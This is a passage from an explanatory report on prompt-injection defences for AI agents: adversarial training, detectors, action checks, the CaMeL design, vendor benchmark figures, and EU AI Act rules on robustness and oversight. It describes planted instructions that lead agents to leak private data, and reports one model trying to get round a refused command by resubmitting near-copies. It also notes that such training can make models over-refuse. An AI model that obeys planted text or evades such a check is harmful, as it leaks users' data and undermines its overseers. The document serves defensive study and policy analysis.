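In the training approach, developers give the model tasks whose documents contain planted instructions, and reward it for completing the user's task without following those instructions. The user doesn't see any change, and the assistant needs no extra check while it works. But as with the adversarial training of image models, the protection may extend only to attacks like those used in training.

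Nasr and colleagues draw on that older research to explain why StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed. Training on a fixed set of attacks had not protected image models either, but searching for new attacks against the model throughout training had helped.

OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way, using attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built that learned through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of attacks on average in OpenAI's own tests of planted text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.21% for that model's successor, an 18-fold reduction.

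Some of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, which supplied the attacks for both training and testing. On attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's contests, Astra failed within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. That implies an average failure rate of at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. The scenarios also differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of how well the training carries over to other attacks.

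Another OpenAI test shows how much a model's resistance depends on the situation. An agent with a browsing task found a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, compared with its 3.77% average on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to bring out bad behaviour, which makes it closer to an adaptive attack. Astra read and engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

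Anthropic's results without additional safeguards also suggest progress from training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in the company's browser tests, 50.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. These models differ in much more than their resistance training, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from that training.

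Training can also make a model too cautious to follow instructions that the user wants it to follow. AgentDyn, a newer set of tests described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties as well as attacks, so a defence that rejects all third-party instructions will complete fewer tasks.

### Separate detectors

A detector is a second program that checks what the assistant is about to read or do and blocks anything suspicious. A company can add one without changing the assistant's main model, and can update the detector when a new attack appears.

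Detectors also raise false alarms. In the AgentDojo experiments, a detector checked every document the assistant fetched and stopped the task if it flagged one. It stopped so many legitimate tasks that the assistant became much less useful. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless documents will interrupt about 18% of attack-free tasks that involve ten documents each.

Making a detector less sensitive lets more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector could not have blocked them without also blocking many genuine messages. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the attacks Google found on the public web.

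Checking an agent's actions avoids part of this difficulty. A message about deleting a file may look harmless, but a command to delete one looks suspicious when the user asked for a summary. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a classifier with Claude Opus 5.5 that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check for certain commands, called Auto-review.

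Such a check works only if the agent complies when the check refuses an action. In a test where Auto-review had just refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a very similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the deliberately poor set-up. Astra did neither. A check on actions can also miss planted facts, because the harmful action may be exactly what the user requested.

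#### How much they add

Anthropic reports that its safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt, or to zero when the model answered without extended reasoning. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

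The two tests used different models and interfaces and counted success differently, so they don't show that the safeguards themselves improved. Their results do show that quoting one number would be misleading for an assistant that both writes code and browses the web.

The best result so far is for Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the agent could still be vulnerable in up to about 2.3% of such situations (at 95% confidence). Real attackers also look for the weakest situation rather than sampling at random.

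### Limiting what planted text can cause

Training and detectors both depend on a model recognising an attack. Other defences restrict what an attack can do when the model fails to recognise it.

A simple defence in AgentDojo had the assistant choose its tools before it read any documents. If the user wanted a summary of the day's email, the assistant kept the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, though the attackers had not adapted to it. The defence could not help in 17% of the cases, because the task itself required all the tools the attacker needed. It also fails if the assistant can't predict which tools it will need, or if it carries planted text over into a later task that uses more powerful tools.

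#### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, deals with cases where the task and the attack need the same tools. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter, which is the only part that can act. Two of CaMeL's ten developers had worked on AgentDojo.

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to find the caterer's latest email and send the lunch order to the address in it. The email contains that address, but an attacker has also planted an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the staff's payslips to someone else.

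1. The planning model receives the worker's request and no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the caterer's latest email, find the address for orders, open the lunch order, and send it to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from an outside sender.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return the address. The planted text may confuse this model, but it can't add a step to the program. No step opens the payslips, so they stay where they are.
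4. The interpreter records that the address came from the outside sender's email. The lunch order, which came from the worker's own files, has a different label.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules. If the rules allow lunch orders to go to addresses supplied by outsiders, the email goes out. If the worker had asked to send a confidential file instead, the rules might require an address from the company directory, and the interpreter would stop or ask for approval.

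Unlike a defence that only lowers the attack success rate, CaMeL still protects the payslips from an attacker who tries a thousand wordings, because none of them can change the program or the rules. It also goes further than isolating the assistant from the rest of the computer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an isolated assistant that is allowed to send email can still send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks which data goes into each message and where it came from.

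#### What the guarantee leaves out

The caterer's email could also give a false address for orders. The reading model would return it, and the interpreter would follow the worker's plan exactly and still send the lunch order to the attacker. The label on the address helps only if a rule forbids using that address. Debenedetti and colleagues noted the same gap in 2024, with a hotel listing written to make the assistant recommend that hotel. The design also does not ensure that a summary is true, since the reading model writes it from the untrusted text.

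The guarantee also depends on the rules, which someone in the company has to write. Rules that are too loose can let confidential files leave, while overly strict ones make the assistant keep asking for permission, which people tend to give. The implementation matters too, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

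The main drawback is that the assistant can complete fewer tasks. If the worker says "do whatever is on Sam's list", the planning model can't write the program without reading the list, and reading it would expose the planner to any planted text. The strict design can't do this task, and a version that lets the list change the plan gives up part of the guarantee. This limit may be acceptable for a bank's payment assistant, but a general office assistant may lose the tasks people most want to delegate. A test such as AgentDyn, which has changing plans and useful third-party instructions, should therefore be harder for this kind of defence than AgentDojo.

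Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, which also tracks where information comes from, according to PYMNTS. Nasr and colleagues did not test any design of this kind, although five of CaMeL's developers took part in their study. Adaptive attackers would probably look for mistakes in the rules or plant false facts instead of attacking the planning model.

### Results for the newest models

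Companies report results for their newest models on a benchmark that Gray Swan assembled from its public contests. The table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The first column comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the second from OpenAI's system card for Astra:

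| Model | Reported by Anthropic, July 2026 | Reported by OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two columns, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests must have used different attacks or settings. The scores therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. In OpenAI's test, Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's. If the same ratio held in Anthropic's test, Astra would have scored about 6%, close to Opus 4.8.

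Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) says that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. However, the system card also says that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

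The contests make this benchmark more independent than a developer's own tests, but its attacks are fixed. OpenAI's version uses 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first months of 2026. The contestants could adjust their attacks to the models they faced, but nobody adjusted them to Astra, which came out in September. Astra's 8.5% is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve in 15 attempts. The same caution applies to Opus 5's 2.0%.

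The same model can perform very differently on two tests. A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark and 31.5% of the time in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported only how well the model resisted known attacks through connected services such as email, according to VentureBeat. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because its recent models almost always passed it.

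## Legal requirements for robustness, and the case against a general one

Developers mostly decide for themselves which attacks to test against and which results to publish. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will turn some of those choices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, and AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants.

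### What Articles 14 and 15 require

The European Commission's text of Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its output and include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

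Researchers generally count resistance to attacks as part of robustness, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes, but the AI Act puts it under cybersecurity. Since a 2026 amendment, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on secure digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Protection against adversarial inputs may therefore depend on how well a general product-security assessment covers attacks specific to AI.

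Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or stop it.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each checker would confirm 70% of wrong matches, two independent checkers would both confirm 49%. The real figure would probably be higher, because both see the same faces and AI output.

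### What a provider has to show

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Annex IV lists what they must document. For mammogram-reading software, the documentation would describe the training and test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why those metrics suit the task. It would also include signed and dated test reports, the expected accuracy for particular groups of patients, an assessment of the oversight needed, and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. Depending on the type of system, the provider either checks compliance itself or needs an assessment by an independent body.

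The monitoring plan may matter most for distribution shift. No test before sale could have included the later scanner upgrade that roughly tripled one AI's recall rate in Scotland.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them shortly before the first deadline in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

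The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15, but it may narrow their scope. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements there. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an early-warning tool in 2031 that nobody had tested under these rules.

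Technical standards are supposed to define what "appropriate" means in practice. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised (a "harmonised" standard), authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other solutions but must describe them in detail.

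In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Four of the standards had got this far by the summer of 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Formal vote closed in June |
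| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to members for comment in May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to members for comment in May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft issued in Germany in August |

Even the quality management standard did not yet give providers the legal presumption, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not harmonised. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the cybersecurity draft covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. Those criteria will need to specify how hard testers try to break a measure, because several of the prompt injection defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke would have passed a test using a fixed set of old attacks.

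### Machines that work near people

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots and other machines that share space with people. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects a machine's safety in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The 2026 amendment took such machines out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must reflect Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them.

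The wording could determine, for example, how many people must be present in a test. The two-armed robot described earlier always pulled back from one familiar person, but not always from two people.

Cars are also largely outside Articles 14 and 15, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-safety law.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Articles 14 and 15. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers security and human oversight but sets no minimum scores.

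In early 2025, NIST researchers added new attacks to AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces used to test AI agents against prompt injection. The new attacks succeeded far more often than the published ones. A year later, NIST asked companies and researchers for advice on how to secure agents.

### Do the rules require people and AI to be tested together?

None of these texts explicitly requires it. Morey, Rayo and Woods object in AI Frontiers that Article 14 and NIST's framework both call for human oversight but do not examine how AI shapes people's decisions. Their own method, Joint Activity Testing, is meant to fill that gap.

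The wording of Article 14 supports their criticism. People can be aware of automation bias and still follow wrong advice, as the doctors in Pakistan did despite their training. A provider could arguably satisfy this part of the article with a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen, even if users kept accepting just as many wrong outputs.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that a duty to make people aware is hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on providers, because automation bias depends partly on design and on the setting in which people work. A software company can't control, for example, how many patients a hospital assigns to each nurse. The 2026 amendment also relaxed a separate duty on staff training, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a particular level.

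The best reply to Morey and colleagues is in Article 9, under which testing must ensure that a system complies with every requirement in the same section of the Act. That includes Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. It is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without testing people. Article 9 also calls for thresholds set in advance, so a provider could commit to a limit on how often nurses follow wrong predictions.

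An authority could probably use this reading to demand joint tests, but a provider could plausibly answer that Article 14 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate" and that it had checked the stop button, the display and the instructions. Much therefore depends on the human oversight standard, which is still a draft. If the standard requires only a design review, most providers will presumably do no more, since following a harmonised standard is the easiest way to comply.

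Article 15 also mentions interaction with people, but only as a source of errors in the system. In the Oxford chatbot experiment, this would arguably cover wrong answers given because users left out symptoms, but it would not cover users who received a right answer and failed to use it.

### The case against hardening most models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, that most companies do not immediately need models hardened against attack. They write that attacks on most companies are unlikely, that hardening lowers accuracy, and that changes to the rest of the system are often cheaper and more reliable. They also estimate that hardening can multiply the cost of training by 100 to over 1,000, far more than the elevenfold increase for ten-step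 adversarial training.

#### When hardening pays

Their cost model compares the errors of an ordinary and a hardened model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through hardening, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, hardening then pays only if:

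z < A · p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

Two of these assumptions matter a great deal. Hardened models still fail often under attack, which makes them less worthwhile, but a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error, which makes them more so. Let q be the hardened model's accuracy under attack, and suppose that a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. Hardening then pays if:

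p · k · q > (1 − p) · z

The table applies this formula to two hardened image models from the RobustBench comparison. It shows the share of inputs that would have to be attacks before hardening paid off:

| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | 2018 model | Leading model in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 15% | 1.5% |
| 10 times | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| 100 times | 0.17% | 0.015% |

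The figures in the last column are probably too low, because the leading model likely loses more than the one point of accuracy assumed here. But the answer depends as much on the cost of an attack as on its frequency, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. They note that a customer who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may move the money abroad, so the costs could differ by orders of magnitude.

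#### Who would attack, and how

They consider adversarial inputs realistic when the attacker knows little or only part of how the model works. In the evaluation they cite, such attacks succeed at most a third of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who know everything about the model. The lower rate is broadly in line with tests on real cars, where altered road signs worked poorly. Attackers with full knowledge are rare and usually have easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan could change the medical record instead.

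That is a fair objection to the forged mammograms from Pittsburgh, but falsifying a record is not quite equivalent to forging a scan. A doctor can discover a false record by looking at the scan again, whereas a forged scan would support the wrong diagnosis.

Raff and colleagues then examine eight cases, mostly from a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would prefer to have people register in person and give them a cryptographic key. In another case, researchers defeated face recognition with a pattern printed on a hat, but the pattern worked much less well on other models and would be obvious to a guard.

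Hardening was one of the few workable remedies in a third case, an attack on the antivirus program Cylance. Anyone could buy the program, take it apart and find text that made it treat a malicious file as safe. The researchers conclude from the eight cases that hardened models help most when a company's data has already been stolen or when customers have their own copy of the model.

Eight published cases are weak evidence that attacks are rare, though, because victims may not notice or report them. As a better test, the researchers suggest having experts check a random sample of the model's outputs. If they find no attacks among 1,000, the true share is below about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). That would rule out hardening with the 2018 model if an attack did as much harm as an ordinary error. But if it did 100 times as much harm, ruling out hardening with the leading model would take about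 20,000 checks. The experts would also have to recognise attacks, which the radiologists who looked at forged mammograms often failed to do.

Other suggestions are to make people register before using the model, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working.

#### What the argument leaves standing

The paper makes exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. It also recommends that every company include robustness in its long-term plans, because models will become the easiest target as other security improves.

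The argument is about attacks, so it gives no reason to skip tests at a new hospital or with a new scanner. It also conflicts less with Article 15 than its title suggests. The Act requires cybersecurity measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider could restrict access and check outputs instead of hardening the model.

### Does it extend to agents that read untrusted text?

Raff and colleagues do not discuss language-model agents or prompt injection. Their assumption that attacks are rare is weaker for these agents, because an attacker needs only an email address and a few sentences of ordinary language. If a company's 1,000 employees each receive 50 messages a working day, their assistants read about 12.5 million a year. Even if one message in a million contained planted instructions, the company would face about a dozen attacks a year. A successful attack could leak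 confidential files, while an ordinary error might only make a summary wrong, so k could be very large.

The cost of hardening is also distributed differently, because a model's developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over many customers. The paper's exceptions already cover such developers. It is less clear how much the training reduces a model's usefulness by making it overcautious.

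The preference for changing the rest of the system applies better here. A company can't require everyone who emails it to register first, but it can limit what the assistant may do after reading an email. Such limits do little against a false account number in an invoice, so the company would still want a model that resists manipulation. It could buy one instead of hardening its own.

Some of these agents will come under Article 15. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and a CV with hidden instructions to recommend the candidate seems to be the kind of manipulated input the article describes. An email assistant that leaks a company's files would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, because those rules depend on a system's purpose and not on who can send it text.
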